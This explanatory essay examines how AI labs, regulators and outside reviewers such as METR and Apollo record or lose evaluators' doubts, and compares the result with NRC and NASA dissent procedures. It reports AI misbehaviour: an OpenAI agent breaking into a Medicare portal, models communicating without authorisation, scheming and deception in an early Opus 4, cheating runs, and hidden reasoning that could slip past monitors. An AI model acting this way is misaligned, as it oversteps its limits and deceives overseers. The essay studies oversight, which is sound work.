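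A company that signs this chapter writes a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company acts in good faith and sends an interim report without delay. The company can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. It must normally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

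The Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, say what would undermine that justification, and describe how the company decided to go ahead. It must also give the AI Office material for reaching a different conclusion, including all relevant test results and an account of the access and resources that evaluators had, including time. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The three days Apollo Research had with OpenAI's Astra model are the kind of detail that belongs in this account. A regulator therefore has a fair chance of learning that an evaluator ran out of time.

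An evaluator who is uneasy about what she saw in the transcripts has less chance. The company must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Suppose that 2% of a test's transcripts contain the behaviour that bothers her. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one of them is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

The company must add any transcripts that materially inform the understanding of a risk, but it decides which ones do. The AI Office can also ask for a larger sample, and with 100 transcripts the chance rises to 87%. But officials need a reason to ask, and they don't know that the evaluator is uneasy.

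The code requires companies to explain what they don't know about how people will use the model, describe the limitations of their safeguards, and leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability. It doesn't require them to say how confident they are in the overall finding or how far their experts disagreed. An official could argue that a serious disagreement belongs in the report anyway, because the company must supply "any information relevant to understanding" its risk analysis. A company could reply that it has supplied the evidence and that one employee's opinion of it isn't further evidence.

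Outside evaluators are better placed than staff to get their doubts to regulators. The code requires companies to use them unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. The company must attach any available reports by these evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and attaching a report doesn't imply endorsing it. An outside evaluator's doubt can therefore reach the AI Office in the evaluator's own words, whereas an employee with the same doubt depends on whoever writes the company's justification to include it.

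The code discusses staff who raise concerns in its section on how companies manage risk internally, where companies promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". Its examples include staff being able to challenge decisions, anonymous surveys finding that they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers acting on internal reports. Because these are only examples, a company doesn't have to run such a survey, and the list of things that go in the Model Report doesn't include one. A company could learn that half its evaluators were afraid to speak up and leave this out of its report to the AI Office without omitting any listed item.

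The office could find out about staff doubts by asking companies, which must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide this information on request. These records might reveal a disagreement if somebody wrote it down. The Commission's powers to demand information began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The code sets no fines, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

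### Three state laws

The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a lab to publish a "transparency report" by the time it releases a new model. A lab with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. So for a released model, the law doesn't give California officials a fuller risk assessment than the public gets.

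A lab must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This could matter a great deal, because the staff who spoke to Axios were worried about internal models. But the law doesn't say what the summary must contain, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. A doubt could be lost when the lab writes the assessment or when it writes the summary, and no outside researcher could compare the two.

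The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of California's wording. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Labs will send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every quarter, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. They must also file a "disclosure statement", which covers owners, addresses and contact people rather than risk. The new office can consider further reporting requirements, so it might be able to ask about staff disagreement without a new law.

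Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day as New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It requires the same summaries as California's law, but labs must also provide them in a machine-readable format. Labs send the internal-use summaries to the state's emergency management agency. The main difference is an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

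| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the lab state its uncertainty? | In part | No | No | No |
| Must it describe evaluators' time and access? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Must it provide outside evaluators' reports? | Yes, if available | No, only the extent of their involvement | As in California | As in California |
| Must it report staff disagreement? | Not explicitly | No | No | No |
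| Maximum penalty for false or misleading statements | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $3 million |

The Illinois penalty figure comes from Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report on the bill as the legislature passed it. For a company that barely qualifies as large, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue.

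All three states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An evaluator's written objection might help show that a statement was unreasonable. An earlier version of New York's law also banned misleading "omissions", according to the National Law Review. That word would have fit a doubt cut from a draft, though the earlier ban applied only to companies that misled people knowingly. The final text drops both "omissions" and "knowingly". A statement can still mislead because of what it leaves out, but a prosecutor has to start from something the company said.

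### A doubt with no place on the form

Suppose a compliance officer at a lab is preparing a submission to a regulator. She lists everything the law requires, assigns each item to a team, and checks that nothing is missing. The evaluators send their test results, and the people who wrote the risk report send the justification. One evaluator accepts every score but thinks the report's conclusion is too strong. The officer asked her only for scores, so that is what she sends. The submission is complete and every sentence in it may be true, but the regulator doesn't learn about the evaluator's objection.

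She could ask the officer to add a paragraph. The officer would then probably consult a lawyer, who would see a damaging statement that no law requires the company to make. If the law required it, the lawyer would have to explain why the company should leave it out. The EU's requirement to describe evaluators' resources is therefore useful, because somebody at the company has to find out how long the tests took.

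Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the wording of a requirement can matter. The statement about "none of the 16 participants" summarizes a result, which is all that the state laws require. But the EU code requires companies to describe how they conducted and scored their tests, so if a staff survey counts as a test, a proper description would have to mention the follow-up conversations.

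If asked about disagreement, companies might write "no material disagreement" every time. But that statement could turn out to be false, and a company that made it with a written objection in its files would be taking a legal risk.

### How OpenAI answers the rules

OpenAI's 20-page *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of laws on advanced AI. It serves as the safety framework that California requires and as the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the EU code. The company also keeps its Preparedness Framework, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

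OpenAI's text follows the rules almost word for word in places. The EU code requires a justification for accepting the risks, along with the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which it would no longer hold, and OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe the justification it documents. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this justification, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the document would mention that some members disagreed with them. The framework doesn't discuss staff disagreement anywhere.

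Some of OpenAI's commitments could still help an evaluator who has doubts. The company treats the results of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. When it decides whether a model has reached a threshold, it considers how robust the test methods were. It also lists employees among the people who may alert it to a safety incident. An evaluator who thinks a test was too weak can therefore cite a rule that makes her objection relevant to the decision, though she can't cite one that requires OpenAI to include it in the Model Report.

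In its public summary, OpenAI says only that it "may" ask outside experts for input, whereas the EU code requires outside evaluators in most cases. The full framework, which the AI Office can read, may be firmer, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI falls short of the code. OpenAI's legal team oversees changes to the document. That makes sense for a text written to satisfy regulators, but it means that a proposal to record dissent would have to get past people whose job is to limit the company's legal risk.

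### Officials who learned late

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government learned of this 84 days later from a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

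Those 84 days include two delays. OpenAI says it didn't discover the breach for about two months, until it reviewed earlier training and testing in mid-August after another incident. It then took nearly four more weeks to tell the government. OpenAI explained that it had wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The government was slow too. Officials read the email on 11 September but didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

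The second delay partly resembles a withheld doubt, since OpenAI kept an uncertain finding to itself until it was more certain. But these accounts contain no evidence that an employee wanted to warn Australia and a manager refused.

The four sets of rules would have done little to shorten the first delay, because their deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. The EU code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for a critical safety incident, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The state laws define such incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic damage, so a break-in at a statistics portal probably wouldn't qualify. None of these rules requires a company to tell Australia.

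Anthropic also noticed some incidents late. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pressed the company about three cybersecurity incidents involving models it was testing. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That is a fair reading of the timing, though it can't be proved.

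This was Casar's second letter. He had sent questions on 10 August and thought Anthropic's reply didn't fully answer most of them. Two of the unanswered questions bear on staff doubts: whether anyone had warned the company that such an incident could happen, and whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. If the answer to either was yes, someone may have raised a doubt that went no further than Anthropic. The company's failure to answer isn't evidence that this happened. Unlike the Federal Trade Commission's demands, a letter from one member of Congress has no legal force, so Anthropic could choose what to say.

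The same letter contains a more likely case of a lost doubt, this one at OpenAI. Casar writes that, according to OpenAI's own report, one of its teams saw models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the significance of this. The team may have been worried and failed to get anyone's attention. Or it may have seen the activity without realising that it mattered, in which case it had no concern to pass on.

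### What an auditor could find

From January 2028, large labs covered by the Illinois law must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the lab can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the lab has published. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

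The auditor checks whether the lab has complied with a section of the law that includes a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To do that properly, she would have to compare what the lab published with the evidence it had. If an internal report described the case for ruling out that a model had reached a risk threshold as tenuous, and the public report described the model as far from that threshold, she could ask who changed the wording and why. Someone who sees only the lab's submissions can't make that comparison.

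The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. That assessment could also help with late detection. Casar asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs of its tests. An auditor could ask for the logs and the name of the person who was supposed to read them.

But if doubts get lost as early as they do in the invented example of 128 doubts, an auditor would still miss most of them. By reading every record, she could find the 16 that the lab recorded but didn't publish. Another 96 were never recorded. She might learn of some by interviewing evaluators, but the law gives her access to materials and doesn't mention interviews. The lab can also restrict her note-taking and require her to read documents on its premises, which makes it harder to compare drafts at length.

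Much of the auditor's work is checking whether the lab followed its own safety framework. The law doesn't require her to decide whether the model is safe or whether a rule-out was correct. If the framework doesn't mention dissent, a lab can ignore an evaluator's objection and still pass this part of the audit. A lab that promised to record every objection would give the auditor something to check. In California and New York, it could also be fined for breaking that promise, so its lawyers might well advise against making it.

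## Published second opinions on lab risk reports

Anthropic has published criticism alongside one of its risk reports and has let outsiders publish criticism of others. These reviews are the closest thing AI labs have to minority reports, the dissents that judges or committee members publish with a finding they dispute. Unlike a dissenting judge, these reviewers have no vote. The reviewers of 2025 and early 2026 also accepted Anthropic's main conclusions and mostly disputed the evidence and reasoning behind them.

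### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025 Anthropic released a report on whether its Claude Opus 4 model might commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company's safety framework didn't require the report yet, but staff wanted practice before it did. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) announced it together with two reviews, one by METR and one by Evan Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team.

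Anthropic (2025) rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The team was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without anyone noticing. They also wrote that they didn't understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a probability.

Both groups of reviewers read the unredacted text and saw additional evidence. One author said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that the internal team had the same information as the authors, checked the facts and redid much of the analysis. The team disagreed with some of the framing but not the conclusion.

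METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes its access in more detail. Anthropic gave METR samples of test data, a draft of the internal review, and the private evidence behind an earlier rule-out. METR also sent the company a checklist of assumptions it wanted to rely on. One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it. Anthropic first replied that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

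Anthropic apparently hadn't looked closely enough at this until a reviewer asked, and nothing suggests it had been hiding it. But a reviewer who relies on a company's answers can't learn what the company doesn't know. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had found more accidental pressure of this kind, affecting 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview. It had previously believed it had removed almost all the sources.

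METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it finished, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report. Anthropic said it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage, but an employee who merely found the risk report overconfident would have had no reason to report noncompliance.

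METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Opus 4 could hide its reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't do this reliably on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive might not be a complex task, since a model could learn never to mention it. This made METR slightly less confident in the conclusion, but it still thought such hidden reasoning was unlikely in Opus 4. METR agreed in the body of its review that the risk was "very low", but called it "low" in the summary. Anthropic later treated the difference between those two ratings as large enough to announce.

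Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern, and they didn't specify in their announcement which ones they did not endorse. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but preferred to publish without waiting for consensus.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new, so METR dropped more than half of the original 23. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems. But METR published only the number of issues in the earlier draft, so readers can't see which doubts led Anthropic to improve the report and which ones it answered in private.

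### Two reviews of one sabotage report

METR was more open about this in 2026. On 11 February, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR then published a review of each version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, lists everything METR removed: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one already settled in private correspondence. METR recommends reading the review of the February version because it covers the report as METR first received it.

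METR agreed with Anthropic's risk rating of "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly with the alignment assessment, the tests and investigations that Anthropic used to look for harmful goals. Models can often recognise an artificial test, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how this affected the results. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment hadn't caught, and suspected that there was more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 had cheated, compared with five for the previous model, though it hadn't tested or checked the two models in the same way.

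Anthropic's report rested on four main claims, including that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from the assessment. METR marked its agreement with this claim as "Uncertain". It still accepted the overall conclusion, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Someone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that METR had declined to endorse one of the four claims.

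METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on the staff survey.

Anthropic's revisions mostly fixed problems in the argument. In February, Anthropic had attributed the risk of harmful goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR objected that other stages could also produce such goals. After the revision, METR withdrew this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's normal training was unlikely to produce them. It also dropped a complaint that Anthropic hadn't said clearly which abilities sabotage would require. METR's objection to the alignment assessment remained in both reviews. Anthropic could rewrite a weak paragraph in a few days, but a thorough study of how models react to being tested would probably have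 taken longer.

Readers have to take some of METR's judgements on trust. For example, Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR thought Anthropic should investigate why. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew the point without publishing the explanation.

The private exchanges also produced a doubt that METR did publish. Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at deception, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults.

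### What a reviewer may publish

METR and Anthropic have a nondisclosure agreement, without which a lab would be unlikely to show outsiders its training methods. Under the agreement, Anthropic reads METR's reviews before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the pilot review, and METR says the process did not change its conclusions or tone. In March 2026, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6, and disclosed the change.

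Anthropic also removes sensitive passages from the public versions of its reports. METR judges whether the stated reasons for these redactions are accurate, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighs the public's interest in knowing, and whether the hidden text matters to any of METR's disagreements. Only someone who has read the hidden text can assure readers on these points. The public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions. METR thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm and told readers little about the risk, though it thought some information from one passage could have been published with little harm. It also found that a passage Anthropic had withheld to protect intellectual property didn't contain any, although it was commercially sensitive. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published the other information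 it had shared privately.

Anthropic had a stronger power over both of METR's 2026 reviews, a general right to veto publication, but did not use it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) says that Anthropic made no redactions to that review either, and that METR hopes to end such vetoes. Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This makes a veto harder to use quietly, because people would notice if METR announced a review and never published it.

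A veto can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose outside reviewers complete 20 reviews and reject a lab's conclusion in four. If labs block three of those four, readers see 17 reviews, of which only one, or about 6%, is negative. The true share is 20%. There is no evidence that Anthropic has blocked a review, but readers can't calculate the true share unless they know how many reviews began.

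METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to internal models and private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which non-public facts could appear in the public report. But none of the companies had a right to approve the public report itself. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

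| Review | Could the company stop publication? | What could it keep out? |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, 2025 | METR mentions no veto | Confidential information |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information |
| Automated research section, May 2026 | Yes | Sensitive information |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No, but it could withdraw before approving any of its information | Any non-public information about itself |

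METR acknowledged that a company could have left this arrangement partway through, for any reason, without readers knowing it had ever taken part. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgment.

METR also limited its own criticism. It depends on good relationships with the companies, and says this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but a reviewer who needs to be invited back may demand stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones. An outside reviewer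 can therefore soften a doubt for much the same reason as an employee, even when the company has no right to edit the text.

### Anthropic's current rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires staff to seek comprehensive internal feedback on each risk report, especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The feedback goes with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. After they approve the report, they must share the feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

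This improves on a process in which executives see only the finished text, because an internal reviewer's objection should reach the people who make the decision and then the people who oversee them. Anthropic published the internal review in the 2025 pilot, but the policy doesn't require it to publish the feedback.

An outside review is required only if a report meets two conditions. It must cover a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and it must be "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. So as long as Anthropic rules out that its models have crossed the threshold, nobody outside the company has to check the report or that finding. If evaluators inside the company doubt the finding, the rule doesn't require an outside reviewer who could consider their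 doubts.

The Trust can request an outside review of all or part of a report anyway. The review can be public or private, so the Trust could receive a highly critical review that the public doesn't see. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

Anthropic's rules for a full outside review are better than the terms METR had in early 2026. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have a general veto. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and the people involved can't have a relative, partner or housemate who works there. Anthropic also wants reviewers to have a reason to be candid. For example, their success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR takes no position on whether it would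 meet this standard. It says it relies on strong relationships with those companies, though it may not depend on them entirely.

The policy asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. METR took about three weeks to review the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, but more than seven weeks to review the section on automated research and more than nine to review the pilot. A 30-day limit could leave little time for follow-up questions like the one that uncovered the training pressure in 2025.

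### A review by Claude

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026. The Trust had not requested an outside review. Instead, the report included a review by Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and told it to look for anything the draft got wrong, left out or hid unnecessarily. The model finished the review in 24 minutes.

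Claude began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It called the section it reviewed candid and largely faithful, and then made three criticisms:

- One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some tests had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about how its models behave, although a less specific account could have appeared.

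Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still published the report, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

The review's praise is worth very little. The risk in question is that Claude models might secretly work against the company, and a model that did so would have every reason to write a favourable review. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the reviewing model is deceptive. Suppose also that an honest model would call the report largely faithful 90% of the time, and a deceptive one 95% of the time. After a favourable review, the chance that the model is deceptive is

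0.02 × 0.95 ÷ (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 2.1%

so the review has told the reader almost nothing about the main danger. The problem doesn't go away if the model is perfectly honest, because Anthropic trained it, and it may share the company's blind spots.

The criticisms are worth more because people can check them. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic admitted in the same document that it had again accidentally trained models on a set of transcripts it had tried to exclude. Some of its filters had been faulty for several generations of models. This supports Claude's complaint about the data. Outsiders can't check the complaint about the redacted incident, but a human reviewer with the unredacted report could.

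A model can also read far more than a person. METR had to ask for documents and wait for answers, whereas Claude could search the company's internal discussions directly. This may be how Claude learned that the decision to raise one of the risk ratings "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. METR's 2026 reviews mention the divided answers to the staff survey, but not an argument over a rating.

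If companies make a habit of this, though, staff may write less in Slack and mention their doubts only in person, because they expect a model to quote their messages publicly.

Such reviews would be more useful if Anthropic followed METR's advice from March. METR recommended using several different models for important checks, to reduce the risk that they would collude or share a blind spot, and having people verify the results. Anthropic probably wouldn't want to give a rival's model access to its Slack channels, but it could run another developer's open-weight model on its own computers. Publishing the instructions and every completed review would also show that the company hadn't just picked the mildest one.

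A model's review is a useful extra check for omissions, but it can't replace an independent reviewer. Anthropic evidently still sees a need for outside reviewers. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in the summer of 2026.

### Apollo's advice against release

METR reviewed arguments that Anthropic had already written, whereas Apollo Research advised on the release decision itself. In early 2025, Apollo tested an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card in May.

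This is probably the closest a system card has come to containing a minority report. The advice was specific and unflattering, and readers could see it on the day of the release. But Anthropic didn't release the version Apollo had tested. It attributed much of the behaviour to a fault it had fixed through further training, so it could publish the advice without admitting that it had ignored it. The company relied on its own tests to show that the final model was better. A card that included an outside tester's objection to the released model would be a stronger example of openness.

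METR later got permission to ask Apollo what it had seen, so METR could check the company's account against Apollo's. Labs don't always let outside testers share their findings with each other, though allowing it is little trouble for them.

### One team's view

All these reviews give the opinion of a team or, in one case, a model, so they show little about how opinions vary among the lab's staff. The Stress-Testing Team's review of the pilot had two authors, who could report their own disagreements but were not required to poll their colleagues. If a fifth of Anthropic's evaluators had thought the sabotage risk was much higher than the official rating, the two authors could have written the same review.

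Outside reviewers are even less likely to discover such a minority by accident. Suppose that 10% of the staff who know the evidence well reject a report's conclusion. If METR interviews one of them at random, it has a 10% chance of finding someone who disagrees. With ten interviews the chance rises to

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The one interview METR completed in 2025 was meant to check the company's factual answers and wasn't a random sample, so METR couldn't have used it to estimate how many people disagreed.

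Reviewers also give their verdicts as a group. METR doesn't report whether its staff were unanimous when they marked a claim "Agree" or "Uncertain", so one METR researcher's doubt could be left out of the review, just as one lab employee's doubt could be left out of the lab's report.

The reviews give little detail about disagreement among staff. METR's 2026 reviews mention that some people gave more worrying answers to the staff survey at first, and Claude mentions the contested rating without saying how many people were on each side. Anthropic could fairly easily find out how many of its staff accept a report's conclusion. Under its policy, it must share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much, but it doesn't have to ask them whether they agree with the conclusion.

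## How nuclear, space and intelligence agencies record dissent

Some US government agencies have a written procedure for staff who disagree with an official finding. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, staff can attach a disagreement to a document before the agency issues it. NASA engineers can take a disagreement up the management chain as far as the head of the agency. When the intelligence agencies write a joint assessment, any agency that disagrees with the majority can add its own text.

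### Non-concurrence at the NRC

Before the NRC issues a document such as an inspection report, several staff members sign a list to show that they agree, or "concur". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC* gives the example of an report reviewed by ten inspectors and supervisors, on the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If one of them had still objected at the end, the list would have shown a non-concurrence next to that person's name. The NRC introduced the non-concurrence option as an interim policy in November 2006.

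Under the rules of the NRC (2020), anyone who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a document can non-concur. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors can't use the process. An employee must normally try to settle the matter informally first. If that fails, the process has six steps:

1. She tells her supervisor and the manager who will sign the document, and normally files Form 757 within five business days. The form asks for her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission, and what she would do instead. She can tick a box to request a written reply and another to ask managers to consider making the form public.
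2. Her supervisor adds comments. A supervisor who agrees with her can non-concur on the same form.
3. A coordinator summarises her objections. She corrects the summary, and the version they agree on goes on the form.
4. The coordinator writes the agency's reply, in enough detail for an independent reader to understand the decision.
5. The form goes to everyone on the sign-off list. People who have already agreed to the document can withdraw their agreement.
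6. A senior manager above the signer approves the reply. Only then does the signer normally sign the document.

Someone else's summary of a doubt can understate it. In the third step, the employee sees the summary before anyone answers it, so the agency is less likely to reply to a weaker objection than the one she made.

The NRC has no deadline for the reply. Managers work to the document's due date, but they should move that date if they need more time, and they may not hold the employee responsible for the delay. In rare cases the signer can issue the document before the reply is done, after coordinating with the head of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the process.

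The NRC keeps every form for as long as it keeps the document it concerns, and its staff can normally read them all. Managers decide whether to release a form to the public, whatever the employee wants, although anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. The document itself usually doesn't have to mention the objection. If changes to the text persuade the employee to concur, the NRC removes any sign of the dispute from the document.

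### Differing professional opinions

Non-concurrence applies only to a document that is still awaiting signatures. Someone who disagrees with an established position or a decision the NRC has already made can file a differing professional opinion. Contractors as well as employees can file one, and an employee whose non-concurrence failed can use it to raise the same issue again.

On a 2002 version of the NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion* form, the employee states whether she has discussed the issue thoroughly with her managers or explains why she can't approach them. The NRC promises on the form that a panel of experts will consider her opinion and that the agency will tell her about any action it takes. The NRC (1999) described the aim as an independent, impartial review by knowledgeable people. This review is more independent than the non-concurrence process, in which a manager directly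 above the person who wants to issue the document makes the final decision. But the agency may already have acted on the disputed decision by the time the panel meets.

### How well the NRC's procedures work

Few NRC employees file non-concurrences. The scale on the NRC's chart of yearly filings from 2007 to 2019 stops at 25, though the agency had thousands of employees throughout that period. Staff may have settled most disagreements informally, as the rules intend, or they may have been afraid to file.

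When the NRC revised the rules in 2020, it used its June 2018 study of reprisals and the "chilling effect" on staff who raise concerns. The revised rules allow discipline for retaliation and direct employees to the inspector general, the union's grievance procedure and an outside federal office that handles whistleblower complaints. They also allow a supervisor to continue an "unrelated" personnel action against someone who has filed, and the employee may find it hard to prove that the action is related.

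Some years earlier, the NRC Office of the Inspector General had found more ordinary problems. Its *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended telling employees the status of their cases, setting expectations about timing, and clarifying who was responsible for what. An employee who hears nothing for weeks may well conclude that filing a non-concurrence was pointless.

POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's comparison of federal dissent channels, found few public cases in which a channel led to change or serious reconsideration. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because successes are harder to see than failures. When an NRC employee wins the argument, the agency corrects the document and removes the sign of her objection.

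The procedure also takes staff time. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended that the NRC keep scaling its responses to the safety significance of each issue. An AI lab would need a similar rule.

### Challenger and Columbia

NASA's procedure exists largely because of two accidents that engineers had worried about beforehand. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, and recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged this advice. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing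 all seven people on board.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the president, found that the officials who made the final launch decision didn't know about Thiokol's original written advice or that its engineers still objected. The managers who did know had treated the matter as settled at their level, so the signed recommendation went up the chain without the objection.

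One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that he had been unable to quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" compared with earlier launches. The testers who felt that a ChatGPT update was slightly off also had a worry that was hard to quantify. Boisjoly was arguing against people who had a launch schedule to keep.

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that three requests for them had failed. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

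The investigators also criticised a slide that managers saw during the flight. Its title suggested that the test data gave a cautious estimate of the damage, but its last line showed that the foam was about 640 times as large as the piece tested. Anyone who read only the title would have missed the main reason to doubt the conclusion. They also found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have asked for proof that it was safe.

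### NASA's formal dissent

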